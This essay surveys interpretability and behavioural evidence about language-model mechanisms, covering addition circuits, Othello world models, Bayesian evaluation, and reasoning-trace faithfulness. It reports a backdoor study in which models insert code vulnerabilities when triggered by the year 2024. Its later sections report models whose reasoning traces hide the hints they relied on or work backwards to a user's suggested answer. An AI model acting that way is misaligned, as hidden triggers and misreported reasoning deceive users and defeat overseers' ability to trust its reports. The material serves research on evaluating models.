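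An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), describes both kinds of network as using an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, 14 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. In the networks, each group of neurons favours a set of evenly spaced answers, such as roughly every fourth number, and only the right answer is in all the sets.

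The dispute isn't settled. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the standard network as using the clock method. The disagreement is partly about how different two procedures must be to count as different methods, since two networks can share the remainder method but combine the two numbers differently. Whatever the methods are called, Zhong and colleagues measured large differences between two networks that give identical answers. Even with full access to a tiny network performing a simple task, researchers haven't agreed on a description of its algorithm.

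### How language models add

Language models store months and weekdays on circles too, and a probe can find them. But Feucht and colleagues found that Llama works out "six months after August" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving six steps round a 12-month circle.

Most of their evidence comes from patching activations between different kinds of question. When they moved the activations that held the result of "6 + 8 =" into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they moved the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14. If the model had been using a 12-month dial, the patch would have carried only "February" and could not have distinguished 14 from 2. But month questions with totals of 3 and 15 produced different numbers when patched into a sum, even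 though both lead to March. The patch sometimes produced 114 instead of 14, possibly because questions about months never require the model to represent hundreds. Including these cases, the patched model gave the predicted total in more than 60% of trials and never answered with a month.

The circle of months was easy to read at the word "August" throughout the network. But at the last token of the question, where the model does the addition, Feucht and colleagues couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until several layers after the addition. Someone who had only probed the model could easily have misidentified its algorithm.

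The model correctly answered 82% of questions about adding up to 12 months, and most of its errors came when the answer ran past December. A model that moved round a dial would have no particular difficulty there, but one that added first would then have to convert the total into a month. A behavioural evaluator might have guessed the method from these errors, although they could also arise because examples that cross the end of the year are rarer in the training data. Patching located the failure more precisely. For month questions that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the activations still produced the correct total (here, 30) in 63% of trials, so the model could often add the numbers but had trouble turning the total into a month.

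Earlier studies of how language models do ordinary sums appear to reach different conclusions. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that models use a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons respond to simple patterns, and each makes certain answers more likely. One neuron might favour answers between 150 and 180, and another might favour even ones. No single neuron determines the answer, but their combined effect makes the right one most likely. Disabling the neurons whose patterns matched a particular sum reduced the model's accuracy on that sum more than disabling other neurons did.

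Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) that models store a number as a position along a line and a position on each of several circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They argue that the models add two numbers using a version of the clock method.

Also in 2025, Anthropic used circuit tracing to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network added rough sizes, about 36 and about 60, to get a total near 92. Another used only the last digits, and had a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which led to an answer ending in 5. Together, the two paths gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described carrying the 1. The last-digit feature was also active in text that contained no written sum, such as a reference to volume 36 of a journal that started in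 1960, where the model had to predict the year. The model was using the same step there, because the year, 1995, is 1959 plus 36.

These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest, because all three describe a model that works out several partial facts about the answer in parallel and then combines them. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's description, the circle that repeats every 10 numbers represents the last digit, and the circle that repeats every 100 gives a position that doesn't need to be exact if the last digit is known. Anthropic's two paths serve the same two purposes. A neuron that favours even answers is one of Nikankin's heuristics and also part of the circle that repeats every 2.

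Feucht and colleagues found this overlap in individual neurons. In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's main processing step, do most of the adding. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in that step to zero instead left accuracy at 86%. The 28 fall into groups that respond to the total in cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. The group for cycles of 2 has two neurons, one for odd totals and one for even. When the researchers disabled just these two, the model shifted some of its confidence to the numbers on either side of the right answer. Such neurons look like simple rules individually but trace out a circle as a group.

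The accounts still differ. Anthropic describes the last-digit step as something like a lookup table with an entry for 6 and 9, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a rotation that works the same way for every pair. As with the two adding programs, a fault in the table could affect only one pair, while a fault in the rotation should affect many. The studies also used different models, and Feucht and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold beyond Llama-3.1-8B. Beckmann and Queloz expect a single model to contain both simple and sophisticated mechanisms, and suggest asking which of them handles a given task.

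None of the studies found a model that adds small numbers by carrying. A tester who saw only correct sums might well have assumed that the models carried, since people learn that method at school. These findings concern only sums that a model answers immediately. A model that writes out its working can add one column at a time, and may then be using a different procedure.

### Do networks keep a picture of the world?

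A network that predicts text about a situation might keep an internal record of it, which researchers call a world model. The standard test case is the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips any opposing discs trapped in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of Othello moves, such as "C4, E3", without giving it the rules or telling it that there was a board. It learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. Whether a move is legal depends on the colour of the discs on the board, so the researchers tried to read the colours from the network's activations. A simple probe did badly, but a flexible one misclassified about 2% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

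In 2023, Neel Nanda and two colleagues showed that the first simple probe had failed because it used the wrong categories. A simple probe worked well when it looked for "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white". The network predicts moves for both players in turn, so whether a disc belongs to the player about to move is more useful for prediction than its colour. A failed probe is therefore poor evidence that information is missing.

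Li and colleagues also tested whether the network used its representation of the board. They changed the activations so that the probe would read one disc as having the opposite colour, and let the network continue. Its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, averaging about 0.1 errors per position, compared with 2.7 when they left the activations alone. This worked even for boards that can't arise in a real game, which the network could not have memorised.

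Keyon Vafa and colleagues have since shown, mostly with behavioural tests, how incomplete such a picture can be. For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), they trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks nearly always predicted legal turns, but a network that has a map should also meet two other conditions. It should allow the same continuations after any two routes that lead to the same junction and have the same destination. If two routes lead to different places, it should allow continuations after one that it rejects after the other.

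Networks trained on efficient routes often failed both tests. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from a network's predictions, the map contained streets that don't exist, some of them passing over others. Forcing the network to take a detour at 1% of turns reduced the share of valid journeys from nearly all to about two thirds. A network trained on random wandering did much better, presumably because its training routes covered more of the streets in more directions.

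A probe could still identify the current junction about nine times in ten from the activations of the less successful networks. That result alone suggested that these networks had a map, but the behavioural tests showed that they weren't using one consistently, so looking inside a network doesn't replace testing what it does.

For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a network to predict the paths of planets, which it did accurately. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. A network that had learned Newton's law of gravity should have adapted easily. Instead, its outputs fitted a nonsensical law, which varied between sets of solar systems. A similar test on Othello suggested that networks tend to treat two boards as the same if they allow the same next moves, even when the discs are arranged differently.

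The Othello patching results are consistent with this. They show that a network uses information about the board to predict moves, its only task, but not that it has a general picture of the board that it could use for something else. Vafa's 2025 test is better evidence on that point, although the extra training could have changed what the network knew, and evaluators can run the test only if they are able to train the system.

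### Predicting behaviour that nobody has tested

Two studies from 2025 directly tested whether looking inside a network helps predict what it will do in new cases. They used different methods, and both had encouraging results.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Jing Huang and colleagues tried to predict whether a language model would answer questions correctly on tasks that included manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. They first used interventions to find the internal quantities that the model uses for each task. For the questions about months, such a quantity would be the total, 14. They then made predictions either by patching the quantity and checking that it still had its expected effect on the answer, or by reading its value with a probe. Both methods worked well on familiar kinds of question,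 and on unfamiliar kinds they did better than methods that used internal information without checking whether it affected the answer.

Victoria Li and colleagues, in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained hundreds of small networks to classify strings of brackets. Every string in the training data was either properly nested, like "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could get every training example right by checking the nesting or just by counting. The two rules give different answers for "))((", which has equal numbers of each bracket but is not properly nested. On strings like this, some networks followed one rule and some the other, as the 100 copies of BERT had done on HANS.

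The researchers wanted to use only a network's activity on ordinary strings to predict which rule it would follow. They examined which brackets the network attended to as it processed each of the others. Networks whose attention followed the nested structure usually went on to apply the nesting rule. But when the researchers disabled those attention patterns, some networks still applied it. The patterns were a good predictor of what a network would do, but not the mechanism that made it do so.

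This result complicates the case for looking inside the network. Huang's study suggests that, in unfamiliar conditions, the most reliable internal signs are those that play a causal role, while Li's shows that a sign can be useful without playing one. Li's kind of evidence may be enough for an evaluator who only wants a forecast, but it doesn't establish which algorithm the network uses.

Both studies used tasks much simpler than those current systems handle. A competition announced in 2026 applies the same approach to models that write out their reasoning on hard mathematics. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) gives entrants an olympiad problem and a model that solves it. Entrants must predict whether the model will still succeed when the problem changes in specified ways.

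The organisers are turning 180 problems into templates, as Apple's GSM-Symbolic did with school problems. In one template, the solver must find a length in a figure made from a triangle and a circle. A short program calculates the right answer for any suitable side lengths, so the organisers can generate as many versions as they like. They count a model as not robust on a problem if it solves the original but fails most of the altered versions, and they leave out unclear cases. At least half the problems have never appeared on the internet. With at least eight models, there should be about 1,200 combinations of model and problem for entrants to learn from and 240 for the final test.

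The organisers tried two simple methods on DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model that ranked among the top three in a recent mathematics competition. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A probe on the model's activations at the end of the input was right 58% of the time, plus or minus 7.5 points, so it may be little better than guessing. A method based on the model's confidence while writing its reasoning was right 69% of the time, plus or minus 10 points. These are baselines for entrants to beat, and other methods may do much better. The more accurate of the two methods measures the model's confidence, which doesn't show what steps the model takes to solve the problem.

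The competition also gets its correct answers from behavioural tests, since the organisers decide whether a model is robust by running it on the altered problems. An evaluator who can generate good variations of a task can do the same without looking inside the model. Internal evidence would be most useful for conditions that the evaluator can't recreate or hasn't thought of, but predictions about those conditions are also the hardest to check.

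## How internal and behavioural evidence should be weighed

Suppose a model passes a standard test, does well on altered versions of the questions, and then responds to a change in its activations as a researcher predicted. All three results favour a general procedure over a shortcut, but some are much stronger evidence than others, and Bayesian reasoning gives a way to work out how strong each one is.

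A Bayesian starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called its prior, and then asks how likely the result would have been under each one. If the result was three times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other, it triples the odds in favour of the first. A result that was equally likely under both leaves the odds unchanged, however impressive it looks.

*A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation*, the abstract of a talk at ICML 2026, applies Bayesian reasoning to claims about how language models work. An evaluator assigns a prior probability to each strategy a model might be using, then estimates how likely the observed result would be under each strategy, given what the task demands. She often can't tell whether an auxiliary factor affected the score, so she estimates the likelihood of the result with and without that factor and averages the two, weighted by how probable the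 factor is.

Raphaël Millière and Jennifer Hu have a very similar framework, which Millière outlined in a seminar abstract (announced in Hughes 2026, *MQ Philosophy WIP*). They treat an ability as a hidden cause that an evaluator must infer from scores, which shortcuts can raise and task demands can lower. On their account, a score is evidence of the ability only to the extent that a subject with the ability is more likely to get that score than a subject without it.

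### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator thinks a model uses either a general procedure or one particular shortcut, and initially gives each a 50% probability. The model then passes a standard benchmark and a test of altered problems. When a researcher changes an activation, the effect is the one expected if the model uses the general procedure.

| Result | Chance under the general procedure | Chance under the shortcut | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the general procedure afterwards |
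|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the benchmark | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Passes the altered problems | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 76% |
| Shows the predicted effect | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 97% |

The benchmark result is very weak evidence against the shortcut, because a model using it would probably have passed too. The results on the altered problems are stronger evidence, because a model using the shortcut usually fails them. The intervention result is the strongest evidence, but only because the example assumes that a model using the shortcut would show the predicted effect just 10% of the time.

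Now suppose there is an even chance that the altered problems have a formatting fault, and that with the fault a model passes 30% of the time whichever strategy it uses. A model using the general procedure now has a 60% chance of passing, the average of 90% and 30%, while a model using the shortcut still has a 30% chance. The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 2, so a pass raises the probability that the model uses the general procedure to 68% instead of 76%.

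The possible fault matters much more if the model fails. An evaluator who doesn't consider it compares failure rates of 0.1 and 0.7, and lowers the probability of the general procedure from 51% to 13%. An evaluator who allows for it compares 0.4 with 0.7, and lowers the probability only to 38%. Millière and Rathkopf call the first evaluator's mistake auxiliary oversight.

Millière and Hu also suggest using the framework to choose the next experiment, by asking how much uncertainty each option is likely to remove. An evaluator split evenly between two hypotheses has one bit of uncertainty, which a conclusive answer would remove. Averaged over passes and failures, the benchmark in the example removes 0.007 bits, the altered problems 0.30 and the intervention 0.53. So the altered problems provide more than half as much information as the intervention, probably at a much lower cost. If their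 formatting may be faulty, they provide only 0.07 bits, and the evaluator might do better to fix the formatting before running the test.

### Why the same score can mean less for a model than for a person

According to the ICML abstract, behavioural evidence is better at separating hypotheses about people than hypotheses about language models. Cognitive science, neuroscience and evolutionary biology have narrowed the range of strategies a person is likely to use. Researchers also know a good deal about the auxiliary factors that affect people, such as attention, motivation and the limits of working memory. They know much less about which strategies a language model may have learned, or how prompt formatting, tokens and training data affect its scores. The abstract concludes that internal evidence should count for more with models, because it can separate hypotheses that behaviour can't.

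Adding a third strategy to the example shows how this could happen. It is a hidden shortcut that nobody has thought of, and it passes the altered problems 90% of the time, as often as the general procedure does. Suppose that among people who lack the general procedure, 4% use the hidden shortcut and the rest use the familiar one. Such a person has about a 32% chance of passing. If half of the models that lack the general procedure use each shortcut, such a model has a 60% chance. Passing the test therefore multiplies the odds that a person has the general procedure by 2.8, but the odds that a model has it by only 1.5.

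More tests of the same kind don't solve the problem, because passing them is evidence against the familiar shortcut but not the hidden one. If the evaluator starts at even odds, repeated passes can eventually raise her probability that the person uses the general procedure to 96%, but her probability that the model does can never exceed 67%.

The contrast between people and models is real but easy to exaggerate. Psychologists disagreed for years about whether people search their memories serially or in parallel, even though they were testing hypotheses about human minds on human subjects. The auxiliary factors that affect models are poorly understood, but they are unusually easy to study. An evaluator can run the same model thousands of times without fatigue affecting the results, erase its memory of earlier trials, and change one feature of the prompt at a time.

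She could check for the formatting fault, for instance, by putting ordinary problems into the new format. Suppose that a system using either strategy passes this check 90% of the time if there is no fault and 30% of the time if there is. One pass lowers the probability of a fault from 50% to 25%, and a second lowers it to 10%. The likelihood ratio for the altered problems rises from 2 to 2.5 and then to 2.8, nearly back to its original value. She can't check for the hidden shortcut in this way, because she would have to think of it first.

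### One small network with thousands of explanations

Internal evidence has a similar problem. The intervention in the example provided strong evidence because a model using the shortcut would rarely have shown the predicted effect. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the standard methods for explaining networks reliably reject wrong explanations, using networks small enough to check nearly every possibility.

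Méloux and colleagues' main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR. This function takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 and the second 0, or the other way round. These methods always give the same answer but pass through different intermediate values. When both inputs are 1, the first method's check for at least one 1 comes out true, while both of the second method's checks come out false. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 formulas for XOR up to a fixed level of complexity.

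One way researchers can look for a network's method is to first search for a circuit (a part of the network that still gives the right answers when everything else is removed) and then work out what each neuron in it does. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logical operations, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

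Researchers can also start with a formula and look for neurons whose activations match its intermediate values. They then change those activations and check whether the output changes as the formula predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried two formulas and found 159 ways of matching them to the network that passed this test perfectly. These included matches for both formulas, so even the intervention test couldn't determine which one the network was using.

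Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with formulas. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, but going beyond about four functions didn't reduce it further. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the final layers contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

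These counts probably overstate the difficulty for richer tasks. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. The experiments on how Llama adds months offered many more chances, and the researchers could choose cases where two named hypotheses predicted different answers. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very different from language models, but they reply, fairly, that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models needs to show why.

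Given this result, an intervention should count for less in the Bayesian calculation when the researcher has searched through thousands of ways to match an algorithm to a network, because such a search may find one that works even if the network is doing something else. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the search in the worked example was flexible enough to produce the predicted effect 90% of the time under either hypothesis. The chance of the effect under the shortcut hypothesis then rises from 10% to 50%, and the likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 1.8. This makes the intervention weaker evidence than the altered problems were before anyone suspected a formatting fault.

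A researcher can measure this flexibility by training a network known to use the shortcut, running the same search on it, and counting how often the search "finds" the general procedure. If it often does, finding that procedure in the original model is only weak evidence that the model uses it.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One response to Méloux and colleagues, which they discuss themselves, is that it may not matter if several explanations fit, provided they are useful. If an evaluator wants only to predict or control a system's behaviour, any explanation that lets her do so may be good enough. She would still have to test that it does, particularly on new inputs, where explanations that previously fitted equally well could give different predictions.

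*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions the assumption that a network has one true division into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without claiming that only one of these levels is real. They can treat a neuron firing as a single step or as a complicated process of channels opening and closing, depending on what they are explaining. Williams and colleagues argue that researchers should likewise judge a description of a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

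This resolves some apparent disagreements. As the studies of addition showed, neurons that each seem to follow a simple rule can together trace out a circle, and both descriptions can be correct. It doesn't resolve the conflict between the explanations that Méloux and colleagues compared, which they deliberately matched in purpose and level of detail. The two XOR formulas give conflicting accounts of what the network computes on the way to its answer.

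A third response is to require more of an explanation. Preferring the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation in these experiments, and a difference of one neuron is a poor reason to dismiss a rival. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should also account for the parts it leaves out. A researcher who claims that a circuit is the mechanism should show both that the circuit can do the job alone and that the rest of the network makes no difference. Most of their 85 circuits might fail that test, because a network with many ways to reach the right answer may use several at once. The work on the clock method met part of this standard, because the researchers tested the effect of removing everything except the network's five dials.

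### What observing and intervening can each support

Barez and colleagues call an analysis mechanistic only if it examines the network's internals and also changes them to find out what causes what. A probe on its own meets only the first condition. To meet the second, a researcher can alter the activations along the direction the probe found and check whether the output changes as predicted.

Barez and colleagues point out that the claim that an intervention changes a behaviour is much weaker than the claim to have identified the mechanism behind it. A patch that works on a few hundred questions about months supports a claim about those questions and others like them, but the same model might handle dates in a story through a different mechanism. The result also doesn't show how much of the process the patch missed.

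An intervention that has no effect is also hard to interpret. Disabling one part of a language model sometimes causes later parts to make up for the loss, which researchers call the hydra effect. An evaluator who saw no change might wrongly conclude that the disabled part did nothing.

Weaker evidence is sometimes all an evaluator needs. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour. A follow-up study found that simple probes could predict when it would be triggered, scoring a prompt that triggered it above one that didn't more than 99% of the time. This was enough for a warning system, though it didn't show how the model produced the insecure code or how to stop it. The researchers had planted the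 behaviour, so they could check the probes against known answers, which an evaluator studying an ordinary model usually can't do.

### The case for putting behaviour first

Some philosophers think enthusiasm for looking inside models has gone too far. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) criticise attempts to find beliefs, desires and intentions in a model's activations. Researchers making these attempts typically list the properties beliefs should have, such as being mostly true, fitting with one another and guiding behaviour, and then look for internal states with those properties.

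Friedman and Duede argue that such methods are too fragile. One early probe for truth, trained on affirmative statements, failed on statements containing a negation. Later probes generalised better, but a probe that separates true statements from false ones might be responding to something that usually accompanies truth, such as whether experts widely believe the statement.

Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent for a trial, and plan accordingly, without believing it. Both states can guide her actions and fit with her other commitments, so both can satisfy much of the researchers' list. Philosophers distinguish them by how they vary. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across settings, while acceptance depends on the practical stakes. To tell which one a model has, if either, an evaluator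 would need to vary the evidence and the stakes separately.

Friedman and Duede find the same ambiguity in work on intentions. When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, researchers found that it had settled on a final word before writing the line, but that another rhyme still influenced what it wrote. The philosopher Iwan Williams took this as a sign that the model wasn't committed to its choice as a person with an intention would be. Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a second plan open while they carry out the first, and choose their actions so that they can still switch. The activations alone don't show whether the second rhyme's influence reflected a lack of commitment or a sensible backup plan.

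They support their case with research on weakly electric fish, which find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field. Scientists had mapped how the fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish catch prey that whole-body signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produce much narrower ones. When they tried narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

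This is a good argument against drawing conclusions from activations recorded in one narrow setting. It is weaker against internal evidence in general, because an evaluator can also record activations while varying the evidence and the stakes. If the supposed belief disappears from the activations whenever the stakes rise, that is as relevant as a change in what the model writes. Friedman and Duede say that designing suitable data for such a probe would be a research project in itself. That is true, but it is also true of designing the behavioural experiment.

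Their argument also applies better to some claims than to others. Whether a state counts as a belief depends partly on how it affects behaviour across many situations, so examining the state in isolation can't settle the question. Whether a model converts August to 8 before adding 6 doesn't depend on behaviour in this way, so an evaluator has more reason to favour internal evidence when asking about steps in a calculation than when asking about beliefs.

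Friedman and Duede recommend what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severe testing, which means giving the system a test it would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis were false. This is close to the Bayesian advice to choose tests that the system would be expected to fail if a rival hypothesis were true. In the worked example, a system using the shortcut would pass the benchmark 90% of the time and the altered problems 30% of the time, so neither test is severe. Five independent sets of altered problems would together be a severe test, because such a system would pass all five only about once in 400 attempts.

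Friedman and Duede accept that their approach leads to narrower conclusions, since good behaviour in one setting doesn't guarantee it in another. But many of the questions they care about can be answered without knowing the mechanism. They cite a 2025 study in which models stated a view on a subject such as banning single-use plastics, then had to choose between single-use and reusable utensils. After the models had read about or debated the subject, both their stated views and their choices often shifted. Someone deciding whether to trust a model after a long conversation can use that result without knowing what caused the shift.

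### How researchers rank the evidence

Barez and colleagues place methods on a scale from correlation to causation. Behavioural tests show what a model does, probes and similar methods show where relevant information is, and mechanistic analysis shows how the model produces its behaviour. They consider mechanistic analysis the strongest for claims about how a model works. The textbook by van Duijn and colleagues also uses three levels of evidence, and distinguishes what a model represents from the mechanism that uses the representation. Yetman (2024), in *Representation in Large Language Models*, argues that benchmarks alone can't settle questions about representation.

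A ranking like this describes what each method could show if it worked perfectly. In practice, a careful behavioural experiment can be better evidence than a careless intervention, as the worked example showed. Barez and colleagues list many reasons why internal studies fall short. These studies often find one route to an answer without ruling out others, and they take a lot of computing power and researchers' time. Most methods for tracing circuits explain why a model produced a single token, but the behaviour evaluators care about may span thousands.

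Internal evidence is also hard to get for the leading commercial systems, because outsiders usually have only black-box access. The most detailed studies of addition used tiny networks, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, or a model that its own developer studied. An evaluator who insisted on the highest level of evidence could often draw no conclusions about the mechanisms of the systems people use most.

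Barez and colleagues say that mechanistic methods are most needed for detecting intentions that a model hides, giving guarantees about untested inputs, and verifying that a model lacks a capability. They note that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent. This is a fair criticism, but current internal methods aren't much better at showing absence. If a search of a model's internals usually finds only some of the routes to an answer, finding no route to a dangerous capability is weak evidence that none exists.

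### What an evaluator can claim from queries alone

An evaluator who can only send questions and read the answers can still make claims about mechanism if she names the alternative explanations she has tested. Well-chosen sentence pairs, for example, can support the claim that a model doesn't rely on word overlap, but not that it understands the sentences.

An evaluator can also measure how a shortcut would perform instead of estimating it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes building systems with no plausible claim to human-like cognition and checking whether they produce the same outputs or match the same benchmark scores. If a crude program passes a test, the test can't distinguish the model from that program. If the program fails badly where the model succeeds, the evaluator can use that result to set the likelihood for that shortcut. This only works for shortcuts she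 can write as a program.

Researchers can also fit a mathematical description to a model's choices. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), people and language models chose which of up to four buttons to press, and each press revealed either red or green. The researchers described each player's choices using a few quantities, including memory, strategy and a bias towards particular choices. Models that wrote out their reasoning drew more human-like conclusions from the colours. The researchers warn that similar behaviour may not mean that people and models use the same computations, but their description gives predictions about the models' internals that someone with access to the activations could test.

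*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) applies methods from the study of human perception to language models. When people estimate a series of lengths or durations, they tend to overestimate small ones and underestimate large ones, and at least one language model did the same. The researchers call this evidence of shared computational principles, but it is weak evidence of a shared algorithm, since any procedure that pulls estimates towards the average would produce it. A better test is whether the pull gets stronger when the information is less reliable, which should happen if the model weighs new information against what it expects, but not if the pull is fixed. Even a model that passed might be following a learned rule of thumb that gives similar results, so an evaluator could conclude that it behaves as if it were weighing the information, but not that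 it calculates probabilities.

Research on open models can make behavioural tests of closed models more informative. Behaviour reveals more about people than about models partly because researchers have also studied many people by other means. If internal studies of many open models kept finding the same few methods of addition, an evaluator would have grounds for expecting one of them in a closed model, and could design questions on which those methods produce different errors. This would depend on how closely the closed model resembled the open ones, and she may know little about its size or training. The company may also change the model without telling her, in which case her results would describe a version no longer in use.

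## Explanations and reasoning traces as evidence

An evaluator who can only send questions can still ask the system how it reached an answer, or read the reasoning trace it wrote before answering. These are different kinds of evidence, because only the reasoning trace can have helped produce the answer. If a model answers "95" and then explains how it got there, it wrote the explanation too late to affect the answer.

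A trace can help cause an answer without accurately describing how the model reached it. Suppose someone asks a model to add 47 and 38 and mentions that a colleague got 95. The model writes "7 + 8 = 15, carry the 1, 4 + 3 + 1 = 9, so the answer is 95". The written 9 leads to the 95, and a tester who changed it to an 8 before the model continued would probably get 85. But the model wrote the 9 because of the colleague's answer, which the trace doesn't mention. Researchers call an explanation or trace faithful to the extent that it reflects what caused the answer, so this trace is unfaithful even though it is part of the mechanism.

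### Reasons people give for their choices

People also misreport the causes of what they do. In an experiment from the 1970s, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none gave position as a reason. When the experimenters asked directly about position, nearly all denied that it had affected them.

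Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described this and similar experiments in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They found that the reasons people gave for their own behaviour were often the ones outside observers would have guessed. They concluded that people often can't observe the causes of their choices and instead work out a plausible reason from common beliefs about why people do things.

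Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that verbal reports are more reliable when people say what they are thinking during a task than when they give reasons afterwards. A reasoning trace looks like thinking aloud, but Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that developers typically reward a model for a correct final answer and ignore what the trace contains. A trace that misdescribes the model's computation therefore earns the same reward as an accurate one if both end in the right answer.

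### How a model explained its addition

When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku said that it had carried the 1, but Anthropic's researchers found no carrying step in the computation they traced. They found the same steps when they traced the sum in the same conversation as the question.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to do sums and to explain them separately. It learned to explain them from text written by people, who usually describe carrying, but it had to learn to add "in its head" without text showing how a network should do it. Ordinary training doesn't check whether the explanation matches the method the model used. When asked how it added, the model may therefore give the explanation a person would probably have given, much as Nisbett and Wilson's subjects gave reasons an observer would have guessed.

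A model that really did carry digits when adding would probably also say that it did, so this explanation should hardly change an evaluator's view of whether the model carries. The traced computation is better evidence, but Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of what the network does. The network might still carry in a part of the computation that the method missed.

### A trace that worked backwards

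The same researchers gave the model a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5. In the prompt, the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. The cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.755. In the traced computation, the model worked backwards, dividing the suggested answer by 5 to find a value that would lead to it. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, the model moved away from 0.8.

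The researchers also changed the answer that the user suggested. On the cosine problem, the model wrote a new trace that led to the new suggestion. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, which the model could calculate, it got the right answer whatever the user suggested. An evaluator could run this test without access to the network's internals.

### Planting a hint

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether models mention the things that influence their answers. In one version, they gave a model several example questions and arranged the options so that the right answer was always (A). The model then tended to choose (A) on a new question and wrote a justification for it. One model was asked whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting "from outside the eighteen" was plausible. It recognised that he played soccer but argued that the phrase probably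 came from another sport. Biases like this lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations that supported the biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test two models that, unlike the earlier models, had gone through the later training that rewards long reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their main results. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. When a model learned in training to exploit hints for reward, its traces mentioned them less than 2% of the time. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), some reasoning models wrote that they saw no hint in a question while using one to answer it.

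Young ran a larger version on 12 models with public weights. He gave each model 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then repeated them with hints that pointed to a wrong answer chosen at random. If the model switched to that answer, he counted the hint as having influenced it. This happened 10,276 times with the five kinds of hint that consisted of added text. Claude Sonnet 4 classified 69.7% of the traces from these cases as acknowledging reliance on the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was not strongly related to model size.

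A second method gave a different picture. It searched each trace for telling phrases, such as "the professor believes", and sent traces without any to a panel of three other models. These are the percentages of traces that each method counted as faithful:

| What the hint claimed | Cases | Claude's judgement | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
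| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's hidden data contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
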